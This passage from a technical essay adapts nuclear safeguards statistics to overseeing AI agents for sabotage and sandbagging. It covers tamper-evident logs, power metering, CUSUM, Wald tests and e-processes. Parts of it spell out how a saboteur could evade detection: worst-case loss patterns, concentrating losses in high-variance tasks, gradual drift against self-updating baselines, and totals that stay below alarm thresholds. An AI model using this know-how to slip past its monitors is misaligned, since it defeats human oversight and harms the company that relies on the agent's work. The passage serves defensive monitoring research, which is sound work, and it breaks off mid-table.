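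A log can have a similar seal. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. If each new log entry includes the hash of the one before, altering an old entry changes every hash after it. The overseer stores the latest hash where the agent can't reach it. A program can later recompute the hashes and compare them with the stored one to confirm that the old weeks are unchanged, so the overseer needs to sample only the new week. Without the seal, an agent could wait until the overseer had checked a week's records and then rewrite them, so the overseer would have to keep sampling old weeks.

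A seal preserves whatever was in the log when the overseer applied it, including any false entries. It also can't show that an agent left out an entry it should have made. Some of the IAEA's seals and cameras therefore report regularly on their own condition, so that inspectors notice a failure in time. An overseer should treat an unexplained gap in a log like a broken seal. The IAEA doesn't take a broken seal as proof that someone has removed material, and its inspectors measure again to find out.

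### Power meters outside the operator's control

Sometimes the overseer can't trust any software on the machines. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers a dishonest operator who declares that a datacentre is only answering users' requests while secretly training a model there. The verifier owns a tamper-evident power meter outside the operator's control. Training on many chips alternates between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the power draw has a rhythm. The detector looks for that rhythm and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs within five minutes, with a 1% false alarm rate.

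Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step was effective, and its strongest form hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. By combining a whole day's observations, they still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Hiding the rhythm also required more computation. In a small experiment, the operator needed 93% more to train the model equally well, or 81% more after retuning the training settings.

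Watching for longer would not have caught the rest, because 25 of the 200 simulated runs left so little trace that the evidence against them did not grow on average. These detection rates come from simulated power data, and the model of honest use has not been compared with measurements from a real datacentre. The simulations also did not include a battery large enough to smooth out the load. Such a battery could hide the rhythm completely unless the verifier also metered the battery or the chips behind it.

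An AI agent would have less control over a datacentre than its operator does, but it might need much less electrical power for a hidden run. The smallest hidden run that Kimpson and colleagues tested used 20% of the load, while eight GPUs are only 1.3% of the 595-GPU cluster. Many AI companies also train models openly on their clusters, and a training detector can't distinguish approved runs from secret ones.

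For a theft that small, comparing total energy may work better than looking for a rhythm. Parshall describes how electricity companies compare a main line's meter reading with the sum of the meters further down, since any difference beyond normal losses means that someone is drawing unrecorded power. BC Hydro, British Columbia's electricity company, combined such comparisons between independent meters with other data to find illegal cannabis farms, each using perhaps 20–40 kW, and cut the theft by over 80%.

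The same comparison could reveal GPUs that an agent had falsely recorded as idle. Eight busy GPUs, at about 1 kW each, would add at most 8 kW to a load of roughly 600 kW. Good meters can measure a difference that small, but to have a 95% chance of detecting it, the overseer would also have to predict the power used by all the honest jobs to within about 0.4%. If the agent had instead recorded the hours as approved work, the comparison would miss them because the power would match the log.

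## Choosing and setting the sequential test

In the running example, an overseer who tests the sum of the residuals once, at task 1,082, has a 5% false alarm rate and a 95% chance of detecting the sabotage. Nuclear inspectors call this the CUMUF test, for cumulative MUF. Avenhaus and colleagues show that if a thief can divide a given loss among the periods in whatever way is hardest to detect, no other test guarantees a higher chance of detection by the end of the record. The drawback is that the overseer tests only at the end, when an agent that sabotages from the first task has already caused a loss of 108σ.

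*Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy*, a comparison based on an industrial-scale reprocessing plant, notes that an inspector can't have both the most sensitive test and the quickest one. The overseer has to decide whether sensitivity or speed matters more. The calculations below assume all error is random, except where they introduce an error in the baseline.

### Repeated looks at an ordinary test

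Running the 5% test after every task and stopping at the first alarm raises the false alarm rate above 5%, because each test is another opportunity for chance to push an honest agent's sum over the threshold. With two tests, at tasks 541 and 1,082, the rate is 8%. With ten evenly spaced tests it is about 17%, and it approaches 100% as the number of tests grows without limit. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that ordinary significance tests are not generally valid when the data determine the stopping time.

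Testing each week's residual separately is worse, because 52 independent tests at the 5% level give an honest agent a 93% chance of at least one false alarm over a year.

The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold at every look until the false alarm rate for the whole series is 5%. Avenhaus and colleagues work this out for their reference plant. With two balances, each test can have a false alarm rate of 3.2%. This is more than half of 5% because the second sum contains the first balance, so the two tests often raise false alarms together. Raising the thresholds lowers the chance of detection only slightly. For a loss of 19.9 kg spread evenly, it falls from 95% with a single test at the end to 93.6%. With 60 balances and a constant loss totalling 500 kg, it falls from 94.5% to 90.3%. The overseer still has to fix the date of the last look in advance and start a new series after that.

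### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test during the Second World War that has no last look. It compares two definite hypotheses, here that the agent is honest and that it takes δ from every task. After each task, the overseer calculates how much more probable the record is under the second hypothesis than under the first. With normal errors, the logarithm of that ratio is:

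> L = (δ/σ²) × (sum of residuals − nδ/2)

The overseer raises an alarm when L reaches ln((1 − β)/α), clears the agent when L falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), and otherwise waits for the next task. α is the false alarm rate and β is the chance of missing the sabotage. If both are 5%, the boundaries are ln 19 and −ln 19, or ±2.94. In the running example, the overseer subtracts 0.05σ from every residual and waits until the sum reaches 29.4σ or −29.4σ.

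Sabotage raises L by an average of δ²/(2σ²), or 0.005, per task. L ends near 2.94 in 95% of sabotage cases and near −2.94 in the other 5%, so its average final value is 2.65. The test therefore takes an average of about 2.65/0.005 = 530 tasks, roughly half the number that the fixed test needs. Clearing an honest agent also takes about 530 tasks on average. No test with the same error rates needs fewer tasks on average.

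Some runs last much longer than the average, and the test is slowest when the truth lies between the two hypotheses. If the agent takes 0.05σ per task, L has no trend, so the test lasts about 870 tasks on average and is equally likely to end with the agent cleared or accused.

Nuclear engineers adopted Wald's sequential test early. Markin and Shipley (1982), in *Timely Detection of Materials Loss*, compared it with two versions of CUSUM on simulated material balances and reported that sequential tests detect losses sooner on average than tests of fixed length. Medical statisticians have applied the test retrospectively to deaths among the patients of Harold Shipman, a British family doctor who committed murders for more than two decades, and to deaths after children's heart surgery in Bristol. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites that work and proposes using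 the test on an AI model that grades other medical AI systems. Clinicians would audit some of the model's judgements, and the test would track how often they disagreed. The proposal has no results so far.

Wald's test is a poor choice for permanent monitoring because it stops once it reaches a verdict. An agent that the overseer clears at task 530 can start sabotaging at task 531.

### CUSUM

E. S. Page's test, published in 1954, continues after the record looks honest. Avenhaus and colleagues describe it as a series of Wald's tests. Whenever the evidence falls to the lower boundary, the overseer begins again from zero, and the series ends only when one of the tests reaches the upper boundary. In practice, the overseer keeps one number, C, and updates it after every task:

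> new C = max(0, old C + residual − k), with an alarm when C exceeds h

The allowance k is the shortfall the overseer tolerates on each task, and h is the threshold. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, derive the same rule in another way. At each task, CUSUM in effect compares every earlier task where the sabotage could have begun and uses the one with the strongest evidence. The overseer doesn't need to know when the sabotage started or to store the old residuals.

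The test never ends with a finding that an agent is honest, so it will eventually raise a false alarm on an honest agent. This makes the probability of ever raising a false alarm useless as a design target. Statisticians instead use the average run length, which is the average number of tasks until an alarm. This is the average time between false alarms for an honest agent, and the average delay before detection for a saboteur when C starts at 0.

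Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, give David Siegmund's approximation for it:

> average run length ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

Here Δ is the average residual minus the allowance, in units of σ, and b is h/σ + 1.166. The 1.166 corrects for C moving in jumps and usually overshooting its boundaries. When Δ is zero, the formula becomes b². *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (2021) finds that related approximations, which use half the 1.166 correction, are highly accurate.

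The usual allowance is half the loss that the overseer wants to detect, which is 0.05σ in the running example. A threshold of 45.4σ makes b about 46.6. For an honest agent, Δ is −0.05, and the formula gives:

> (e^4.66 − 4.66 − 1) / 0.005 ≈ 20,000 tasks between false alarms

For the saboteur, Δ is +0.05:

> (e^−4.66 + 4.66 − 1) / 0.005 ≈ 734 tasks until detection

Testing each task separately, at the same false alarm rate, would be far slower. The threshold would be 3.89σ, and the test would take about 13,300 tasks on average to detect the sabotage.

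Times between false alarms roughly follow an exponential distribution, so with an average of 20,000 tasks, an honest agent has nearly a 40% chance of setting off an alarm in its first 10,000. Raising the threshold to 52.1σ doubles the average to 40,000 tasks and lengthens the detection delay only from 734 to 867 tasks. The overseer can therefore choose the threshold based on how many false alarms the company can investigate. At 50 tasks a day, an average of 20,000 tasks between false alarms would mean one needless investigation about every 400 days.

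Wang and Xie also approximate the best achievable delay by dividing the logarithm of the time between false alarms by the average evidence per task. The approximation holds only in the limit, as false alarms become extremely rare. In the running example it gives ln(20,000)/0.005, or about 1,980 tasks, which is far too high.

Gary Lorden and George Moustakides proved that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case detection delay among tests with the same average time between false alarms. But their proof holds only if the overseer knows exactly how the residuals are distributed with and without sabotage, and Wang and Xie warn that performance suffers when the assumed distributions are wrong.

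A small error in the baseline can seriously degrade the test. If the baseline is 0.05σ too high, an honest agent appears to fall short by 0.05σ on every task, which equals the allowance. Δ is then zero, and the average time between false alarms falls from 20,000 tasks to b², or about 2,170. If the baseline is 0.05σ too low, the saboteur's apparent loss is only 0.05σ, and the detection delay rises from 734 tasks to about 2,170.

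*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026), which designs a CUSUM for AI models in mobile networks, derives a general form of this result. If the bias shifts by up to ε after calibration, the safety margin on each side shrinks by ε, so the guarantee holds only if ε is less than half the loss the test is meant to detect. In the running example, an error of 0.05σ is exactly at that limit. The paper did not simulate such a shift.

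A larger allowance reduces false alarms against an honest agent but slows the detection of sabotage. With an allowance of 0.1σ and the same threshold, false alarms are at least 20,000 tasks apart on average, even if the baseline is 0.05σ too high. But detecting a loss of 0.1σ now takes about 2,170 tasks when the baseline is correct, and 20,000 when the baseline is 0.05σ too low.

### Power-one tests and e-processes

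Some overseers will want to watch indefinitely and still keep the total chance of ever accusing an honest agent below 5%. A power-one test does this with a threshold that rises slightly faster than chance can carry the sum. Avenhaus and colleagues give a version in which the overseer raises an alarm when the sum of the residuals exceeds:

> σ√((n + m)(−2 ln α + ln(n/m + 1)))

Here α is the limit on the total false alarm rate, and m is a positive number that sets how the false alarm risk is spread over time. With α = 5% and m = 100, the threshold at task 921 is 92σ, which is also the saboteur's expected total at that task. A single 5% test there would have a threshold of 50σ.

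The test's other guarantee, which gives it its name, is that it eventually detects any constant loss with probability one. Statisticians call the chance of detection "power". The guarantee holds because a constant loss adds up in proportion to n, while the threshold grows only a little faster than √n. The overseer doesn't have to guess the size of the loss, but a small one takes many tasks to detect. At 0.05σ per task, the expected total reaches the threshold only after about 4,000 tasks.

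An e-process gives the same protection through a series of bets. The overseer starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes all of it on each task, at odds that would be fair if the agent were honest. If the agent is honest, the overseer can't expect to get richer, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the overseer's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Raising an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore keeps the total false alarm rate to at most 5%, however long the betting continues.

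For the running example, a suitable bet multiplies the wealth after each task by:

> e^(λx/σ − λ²/2)

Here x is the residual and λ is the size of the bet. If the agent is honest and its errors are normal, the average multiplier is exactly 1 for any λ. If the agent takes δ per task, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of λδ/σ − λ²/2 per task. This growth is largest at λ = δ/σ = 0.1, where it is 0.005. The wealth then reaches 20 after about ln(20)/0.005 ≈ 600 tasks. This is Wald's test with no lower boundary and an upper boundary of 20 instead of 19.

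The overseer usually won't know δ, and a badly chosen bet can be useless. With λ = 0.05, detection takes about 800 tasks. With λ = 0.2, the wealth doesn't grow on average, because losses from unlucky tasks cancel the gains. The overseer can instead divide the stake among several bets. With a quarter of the stake on each of 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, the total reaches 20 by the time the best bet has multiplied its share by 80, which takes about 880 tasks. Spreading the stake over all possible values of λ along a bell curve gives the power-one test above.

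*Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (2026) points out that an analyst can stop an e-process after a suspicious run of residuals and still have valid evidence, whereas a p-value requires a sample size fixed in advance and Wald's test requires boundaries set in advance. In a simulation in *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), a test of this kind had a false alarm rate of 4.2% over 500 observations, even though the simulated analyst made aggressive use of the freedom to stop. Being able to choose when to stop suits an investigation in which a manager may ask for another month of data because the first month looked odd.

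Researchers have already applied e-processes to the output of AI models. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) uses them to decide, token by token, whether a text carries a hidden statistical mark. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' detector of leaked model weights also combines evidence in a way that remains valid whenever the overseer stops the test.

A simple e-process is slower to detect sabotage that follows a long honest record, because the logarithm of the bettor's wealth falls by an average of 0.005 per honest task. After 10,000 honest tasks the wealth has shrunk to about e^−50, and an agent that then began to sabotage could continue for about 10,600 tasks before the wealth reached 20. E-detectors solve this by starting a new bet at every task and adding up the wealth of all the bets. *E-detectors* (2022) develops the method for cases where the overseer can't specify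 the distribution of the residuals. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), it provided the first test with a proven average run length for many such problems.

*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves two guarantees for a detector that alarms when the total reaches A. False alarms come at least A tasks apart on average, and the chance of one within the first m tasks is at most m/A. With A = 20,000, an honest agent has at most a 5% chance of triggering an alarm in its first 1,000 tasks. The paper also describes a version that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. In that version, the stakes of all the bets may total at most one unit, so later bets have to be very small. If the bet that starts at task s has a stake of 1/(s(s + 1)), sabotage that begins at task 10,000 takes about 4,300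 tasks to detect.

### Correlated balances and the independence transformation

Wald's test and the CUSUM formula assume that errors in successive residuals are independent. Neighbouring material balances violate this assumption because they share a stock measurement, which enters them with opposite signs. If the operator overestimates the stock at the end of one period by 6 kg, that period's balance shows a false gain of 6 kg and the next shows a false loss of 6 kg.

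Persistent errors have the opposite effect, since they push every balance in the same direction. In the budget for the Karlsruhe reference plant, non-adjacent balances have a correlation of 0.41. Adjacent balances share a stock measurement, which cancels much of this correlation and leaves 0.13.

The independence transformation subtracts from each balance whatever the earlier balances predict about it. For the second balance, this is:

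> transformed MUF₂ = MUF₂ − (covariance of MUF₁ and MUF₂ / variance of MUF₁) × MUF₁

Suppose the random error has a standard deviation of 3 kg for each stock measurement and 1 kg for the transfers in each period, and there are no persistent errors. Each balance then has a variance of 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, and consecutive balances have a covariance of −9. In the example with the 6 kg mistake, the second balance is 6 kg, or 1.38 standard deviations. But after a first balance of −6 kg, the overseer should expect a second balance of (−9/19) × (−6), or 2.84 kg. Subtracting this leaves a transformed balance of 3.16 kg. Its standard deviation is 3.84 kg, so it is only 0.82 standard deviations, which is much less suspicious.

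Dividing each transformed balance by its standard deviation gives the standardised independent transformed MUF, or SITMUF. For a long sequence, the overseer lists the variances and covariances of all the balances in a matrix Σ, finds the lower-triangular matrix C for which Σ = CCᵀ, and multiplies the balances by the inverse of C. Sandia National Laboratories' *Historical context* credits the idea to Pike and Woods and this simpler calculation to Picard. Alarm thresholds for the transformed sequence depend only on its length, so the overseer doesn't need a new simulation for every plant. Sandia also reports that papers from the late 1980s onward found CUSUM on SITMUF works well against a wide range of losses when nobody knows the pattern in advance.

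The transformation needs an accurate Σ. Burr and Hamada (2014) found that the method tolerates modest errors in Σ over a large number of idealised plants, but not necessarily at any particular one, so an overseer with only one plant or agent can't rely on the errors averaging out. The transformation can also remove the evidence of theft. A loss that has been constant since the first period looks much like a persistent error, so the earlier balances predict most of what the later ones contain.

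An AI agent's residuals can be correlated for similar reasons. A computing job that runs past midnight on Sunday may have hours that are metered in one week and logged in the next, and an agent that works through ten similar tasks in a row may find them all unusually hard. If the correlation is 0.2 between neighbouring tasks and falls fivefold with each further step, the variance of a long sum of residuals is 1.5 times as large as for independent tasks. In the running example, this would cut CUSUM's average time between false alarms from 20,000 tasks to roughly 5,600. The overseer could apply the same transformation to the task residuals, estimating the correlations from a period of honest work.

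### Tests for an uncertain honest model

The independence transformation corrects for errors whose size the overseer knows. With AI agents, the overseer may not have a reliable description of honest behaviour. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that statisticians should treat a deployed language model as a process in which each prompt and answer may depend on what came before. The overseer would reduce every interaction to a score, learn how the score normally behaves given earlier scores, and apply a sequential test to deviations from that behaviour. After an alarm, the old guarantees may no longer apply, and the overseer may have to rebuild them for the new conditions. The article proposes a research programme and reports no experiments.

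A monitor can handle uncertainty by specifying a range of honest behaviour and betting only at odds that would be fair or unfavourable to it throughout that range. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated agent that walks along a line of cells. The model assumes that a move succeeds 65–85% of the time, but wind makes moves to the right succeed 95% of the time. A bet that multiplies the monitor's wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure is acceptable, because even at a success rate of 85% the average multiplier is 0.995. With the wind, the wealth reaches 20 after about 67 moves to the right. A bolder bet that multiplies wealth by 1.18 after a success and by 0 after a failure has a higher average multiplier, but it loses everything the first time a move fails.

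The same approach can protect the running example from an uncertain baseline. If the overseer knows only that the baseline is right to within 0.05σ, the odds must be fair to an honest agent that appears to fall short by 0.05σ. This halves the loss the test can use and cuts the best growth rate to a quarter, from 0.005 to 0.00125 per task. Detection then takes about 2,400 tasks instead of 600, even if the baseline is correct. If the baseline is 0.05σ too low, the wealth never grows on average. The false alarm guarantee still holds, but persistent error in the baseline still limits what the test can detect.

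Kurečka and colleagues also show that detection depends heavily on the information the monitor uses. When the simulated agent moved left 90% of the time, a monitor that knew the wind in advance would have needed about 130 steps. A monitor that learned about every cell separately needed about 2,100, because it did not use the fact that the wind was the same everywhere. One that used the agent's position and pooled the evidence from all the cells needed about 350. A monitor that used only the probability of each outcome under the model needed about 1,200, and it could detect nothing when the agent moved left and right equally often, because the errors in the two directions cancelled. An overseer of AI agents faces a similar choice between keeping a separate account for each kind of task, which means learning slowly, and using one overall score, in which a surplus on some tasks can hide a shortfall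 on others.

For work that either passes or fails, the model of honest behaviour can be a predicted chance of success for each task. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, designed a CUSUM that checks whether events occur as often as a model predicts. It needs only the predictions and the outcomes, so the overseer could use it without access to the agent's internals. They tested it on simulated data and an image classifier. They also warn that quality engineers compare new data with a target or with an estimate from a preliminary period, while researchers who study drift in machine learning often use the average of all observations, including the current one. An overseer who adopts drift-detection software should replace that average with a fixed baseline. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) shows how an attacker could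 exploit a baseline that updates itself. In experiments with groups of AI agents, a hidden adversary that changed its behaviour gradually escaped detection and gained a large long-term influence over the other agents. The drawback of a fixed baseline is that the CUSUM also accumulates legitimate changes.

Estimating the honest model from data also weakens the guarantee. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a method called E-valuator, in which a second model scores each step of an AI model's work and an e-process compares the scores with those of successful and unsuccessful attempts. The false alarm limit would be exact if the two score distributions were known exactly, but when researchers estimate them from a sample, the limit holds only with high probability because the sample may be unrepresentative.

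If an AI judge supplies the scores, a change in the judge can look like a change in the agent. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses an e-process anchored to human labels to determine which of the two has changed. Auditors also like to follow up whatever looks suspicious. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) provides tests that remain valid when the auditor chooses the next case based on earlier results.

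### Matching the test to the aim

Each test in the running example meets a different criterion, so the figures can't be used to rank them. The fixed test needs 1,082 tasks for a 95% chance of detection by a set date. Wald's test takes 530 tasks on average and the e-process takes 600, but some runs take far longer. The e-process limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%, while CUSUM, with a delay of 734 tasks, raises a false alarm every 20,000 tasks on average. An overseer who wants CUSUM's quick response to late sabotage has to accept that honest agents will sometimes be investigated.

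Avenhaus and colleagues warn that running every test at once would let the combined false alarm rate get out of control, so the overseer still has to choose. They suggest using two tests, one on the sum of the original balances and one on the transformed balances, and dividing the permitted false alarm rate between them. For two CUSUMs, the overseer could set each to average 40,000 tasks between false alarms, which keeps the combined average at roughly 20,000 tasks or more.

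| Aim | Suitable test | Result in the running example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict on a fixed date | Cumulative test | 95% detection at task 1,082 | No earlier warning |
| A few planned looks before a fixed date | Cumulative test with raised thresholds | Slightly below 95% by task 1,082 | The schedule must be fixed in advance |
| A quick verdict of honest or dishonest | Wald's test | About 530 tasks on average | Monitoring ends when the agent is cleared |
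| Permanent monitoring for sabotage that may start at any time | CUSUM | About 734 tasks on average, with a false alarm every 20,000 | Sensitive to errors in the baseline |
| Detecting a constant loss of unknown size, with a lifetime limit on false alarms | Power-one test | Expected loss reaches the threshold at about task 920 | Slow if the sabotage starts late |
| Freedom to stop or extend the test at any time | E-process | About 600 tasks with the best bet | Needs a well-chosen bet, and slow if the sabotage starts late |
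| Permanent monitoring when the honest distribution is uncertain | E-detector | At least 20,000 tasks between false alarms if A = 20,000 | Cautious bets delay detection |

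## Planning for an agent that chooses its own pattern of loss

The running example assumes that the agent takes 0.1σ from every task. A real saboteur could wait before starting, stop for a while, take more from some tasks than from others, or take less as the record grows. The overseer has to choose a test without knowing which pattern the agent will follow, so it needs to know how much an agent could take by using the pattern that each test is worst at detecting.

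Nuclear analysts treat this as a game between an inspector and a thief. Avenhaus (1982), in *Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods*, argues that once the inspector fixes the false alarm rate, the solution depends only on the measurement errors and the size of the loss, because the thief then wants to minimize the detection probability and the inspector wants to maximize it. This was a reply to critics who objected that game theory requires values for what each side gains and loses, which nobody can estimate.

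### The best guaranteed test

Avenhaus and Jaech solved this game in 1981. The thief divides a total loss M among n balance periods in any way. The inspector waits until the end, sees all n balances, and may combine them in any test with the chosen false alarm rate. If the errors are normal and the inspector knows their variances and covariances, the best guarantee comes from adding up the balances and testing the sum:

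> guaranteed detection probability = Φ(M/s − 1.645)

Here s is the standard deviation of the sum, and 1.645 is the standard normal value for a 5% false alarm rate. The stock measurements between the first and the last cancel out of the sum, so the best test doesn't use them.

Avenhaus gives the proof, which has two halves. However the thief divides the loss, it raises the sum by M on average, so the inspector has the same chance of detecting every pattern. It remains to show that the thief can hold the inspector to that figure. An inspector who knew the pattern could normally do better by giving more weight to the periods in which the loss was large compared with the error. The thief can make this knowledge worthless by choosing:

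> loss in period i = M × (covariance of balance i with the sum) / (variance of the sum)

The best weights for this pattern are all equal, so even an inspector who knew the pattern exactly would use the plain sum. Any other pattern would give an informed inspector a better chance of detecting the loss.

If the errors are independent and have the same variance, the worst-case pattern is an equal loss in every period, as in the running example. If they are independent but their variances differ, the worst-case loss in each period is proportional to the variance of that period's error.

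Suppose an agent does 500 routine tasks with a standard deviation of one hour each and 500 research tasks with a standard deviation of three hours each. The sum has a standard deviation of 71 hours, so the agent can waste 116 hours with a 50% chance of detection. The worst-case pattern takes 12.6 minutes from each research task and 1.4 minutes from each routine one. If the agent instead took seven minutes from every task, an overseer who guessed this could give the routine tasks more weight and detect the sabotage 86% of the time. An overseer looking for sandbagging should therefore expect most of it in the work whose results vary most.

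### The conflict between certainty and speed

The guarantee holds only if the inspector waits until the end of the record. Avenhaus distinguishes "secure" detection, which means a high probability of detection by that point, from "timely" detection, and warns that the two aims may conflict.

*Game Theoretical Treatment of Material Accountability Problems* (Avenhaus and Frick, 1974) had already shown this for an inspector who tests each balance separately and divides the permitted false alarm rate among the tests. A single balance for the whole period always gave the highest chance of detection. In the running example, dividing the 1,082 tasks into ten blocks and testing each separately would give the overseer a 48% chance of detecting the sabotage, compared with 95% for one test on the total.

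More balances give more opportunities for an early alarm, but each test is less likely to raise one. In Avenhaus and Frick's calculations, the expected detection time first fell and then rose as the number of balances increased. They suggest first choosing a minimum detection probability, then using as many balances as that minimum allows.

Testing the running sum after every period lowers the chance of detection much less, but it changes the worst-case pattern. Avenhaus and colleagues show that the thief should take everything in the last period, because the earlier tests use up part of the permitted false alarm rate while there is nothing to find. In the plant's two-balance example, a thief who waits until the second period lowers the chance of detecting the 19.9 kg loss from 93.6% to 92.6%. Separate tests on the two transformed balances depend far more on the pattern. They detect the loss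 88% of the time when the thief divides it equally and 99.9% when it all occurs in the second period.

### Loss patterns over 60 periods

Avenhaus and colleagues simulated several tests on the Karlsruhe reference plant over 60 periods, without recalibration and with a total false alarm rate of 5%. The table gives the probability of detection by the end for three of the tests:

| Total loss | Periods with a loss | Sum, tested every period | CUSUM on original balances | Two-sided CUSUM on transformed balances |
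|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kg | 1 to 40 | 11.7% | 9.4% | 99.8% |
| 50 kg | 11 to 50 | 6.6% | 9.4% | 95.7% |
| 50 kg | 21 to 60 | 6.0% | 9.4% | 99.9% |
| 50 kg | 10 to 15 and 35 to 40 | 9.4% | 9.4% | 99.9% |
| 50 kg | Every fifth, from 11 to 46 | 6.4% | 9.4% | 94.5% |
| 50 kg | All 60, worst-case pattern | 8.5% | 9.3% | 5.3% |
| 500 kg | All 60, worst-case pattern | 90.3% | 94.4% | 26.4% |

A thief who took 50 kg in the first 40 periods would almost certainly trigger the CUSUM on transformed balances. Spreading the same 50 kg over all 60 periods would reduce the chance of detection to 5.3%, barely above the false alarm rate. No test could do much better, because the guaranteed detection probability for 50 kg in this plant is 9.3%.

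Given the plant's covariances, the worst-case pattern for a 50 kg theft is almost constant, at about 0.83 kg per period and about 1% more in the first and last. The persistent error is typically 2.6 kg per period, so an instrument that has read slightly wrong since the start could easily produce the same record. After a few periods, the earlier balances predict the steady loss, so the transformation removes most of it.

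A loss that starts later departs from the prediction. When the thief began in period 21, the CUSUM on transformed balances raised the alarm at period 31.5 on average, after about 14 kg had gone. When the thief began in period 1 and stopped after period 40, the test showed little until the loss ended. It then raised the alarm at period 49.5 on average, because the balances had fallen below their predicted level, as if the plant were gaining material. A one-sided test for losses would probably have missed this, so the overseer needs a two-sided test on the transformed record.

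The same contrast would help an overseer whose baseline is wrong by a constant amount. In the running example with b = 0.05σ, suppose the agent works honestly for 2,000 tasks and sabotages the next 2,000. The baseline error affects both halves equally, so it cancels when the overseer compares them. An overseer who knows where to divide the record detects the sabotage 94% of the time. If the agent instead sabotages all 4,000 tasks, it takes twice as much, yet a test on the sum detects it only 60% of the time. An unexplained improvement in an agent's work could mean that sabotage has just stopped.

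No single test detected every pattern of loss well, so Avenhaus and colleagues recommend running one test on the sum and one on the transformed balances. With a 2.5% false alarm rate for each, the guaranteed chance of detecting a 500 kg loss falls modestly, from 94.5% to about 90%, and the pair also covers losses that start or stop. Neither test reliably detects a small constant loss. Even if the whole 5% false alarm rate were allotted to the sum, a thief who took 254 kg over the 60 periods would have only a 50% chance of being detected.

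### A thief who can stop

The Avenhaus–Jaech theorem assumes that a late alarm is no worse than an early one and that the thief commits to a plan at the start. *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) drops both assumptions in a two-period game. The thief needs one unit of material, and any smaller amount is worthless. After the thief takes some of it in the first period, both players see the first balance. The inspector can raise an alarm at once. If the inspector doesn't, the thief can take the rest or give up, and the inspector then sees the second balance and makes a final decision.

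An undetected theft is worth +1 to the thief and −1 to the inspector. An alarm is worth −b to the thief and −a to the inspector, whether it is true or false. Material taken in the first period lowers the inspector's payoff further, by d for a full unit, because it has been missing for longer. Avenhaus and Zamir looked for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own.

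When d is zero and the thief can't change plans, the inspector ignores the first balance and tests the sum. When early detection matters, the inspector uses the first balance too, and the thief responds by taking less at first. With a = 0.7 and b = 1.2, raising d from 0.05 to 0.6 reduces the thief's first removal from 0.495 to 0.30 of a unit. The chance of detection rises only from 54% to 56%, while the false alarm rate rises from 15% to 20%. Detection is poor throughout because the error in each balance is about as large as the amount the thief needs.

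In the equilibrium Avenhaus and Zamir computed, the thief never uses the option to give up. It either behaves honestly in both periods or starts stealing and finishes unless an alarm sounds first. Avenhaus and Zamir assumed that the thief considers only one size of first removal. They believe this holds in general but did not prove it.

The inspector's loss from an alarm strongly affects how often the thief steals. With b = 1.2 and d = 0.05, the thief steals 6% of the time if the inspector loses a tenth as much from an alarm as from an undetected theft, and 84% of the time if the inspector loses nine-tenths as much. The test hardly changes between the two cases. A company that would lose a lot of money by suspending a useful agent is like the inspector in the second case.

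Heavier penalties can reduce theft but increase undetected theft. With a = 0.8 and d = 0.05, raising the thief's penalty from 0.4 to 6 cuts the frequency of theft from 87% to 41%. But the inspector responds with a laxer test, so the chance that a theft occurs and goes undetected rises from 12% to 35%.

The inspector can avoid this result by announcing a test in advance and committing to it, which game theorists call leadership. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, regard it as a natural part of the subject. Avenhaus and Zamir cite an earlier proof that the thief then behaves honestly, though only because honesty and theft are equally attractive. A slightly stricter test makes honesty the better choice. In their simpler game without timing, the payoffs imply that a test deters theft if:

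> detection probability > (1 + hα)/(1 + b)

Here α is the false alarm rate, and b and h are the thief's penalties for a justified alarm and a false one, in units of the gain from success. Suppose α is 5% and the penalty for a false alarm is half that for a justified one. If the penalty for a justified alarm equals the gain from success, the detection probability must exceed 51%. If the penalty is nine times the gain, 12% is enough.

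Deterrence of this kind is the stated purpose of nuclear inspection. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, quote the IAEA's aim of deterring violations "by the risk of early detection". Deterrence may not work on AI agents. If an agent doesn't care whether the company retrains it or shuts it down, b and h are zero, and no test can deter it. An overseer who doesn't know what an agent values should plan to detect sabotage rather than deter it.

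### The square-root law

The guaranteed detection probability also shows how much an agent could take without being likely to trigger an alarm. For a test with 5% false alarms, the chance of detection is 50% when the total loss equals 1.645 standard deviations of the sum. With random error only:

> total loss at 50% detection = 1.645σ√n

Over 10,000 tasks this is 164σ. By the Avenhaus–Jaech theorem, no test with the same false alarm rate can guarantee more than a 50% chance of detecting that total, because an agent that spreads the loss evenly across tasks limits every such test to at most 50%. A more cautious agent that accepts only a 10% chance of detection can take 36σ.

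With a persistent error, the loss at 50% detection becomes 1.645√(nσ² + n²b²), which eventually grows in proportion to n. For b = 0.05σ:

| Tasks | Total, random error only | Per task | Total, b = 0.05σ | Per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16σ | 0.16σ | 18σ | 0.18σ |
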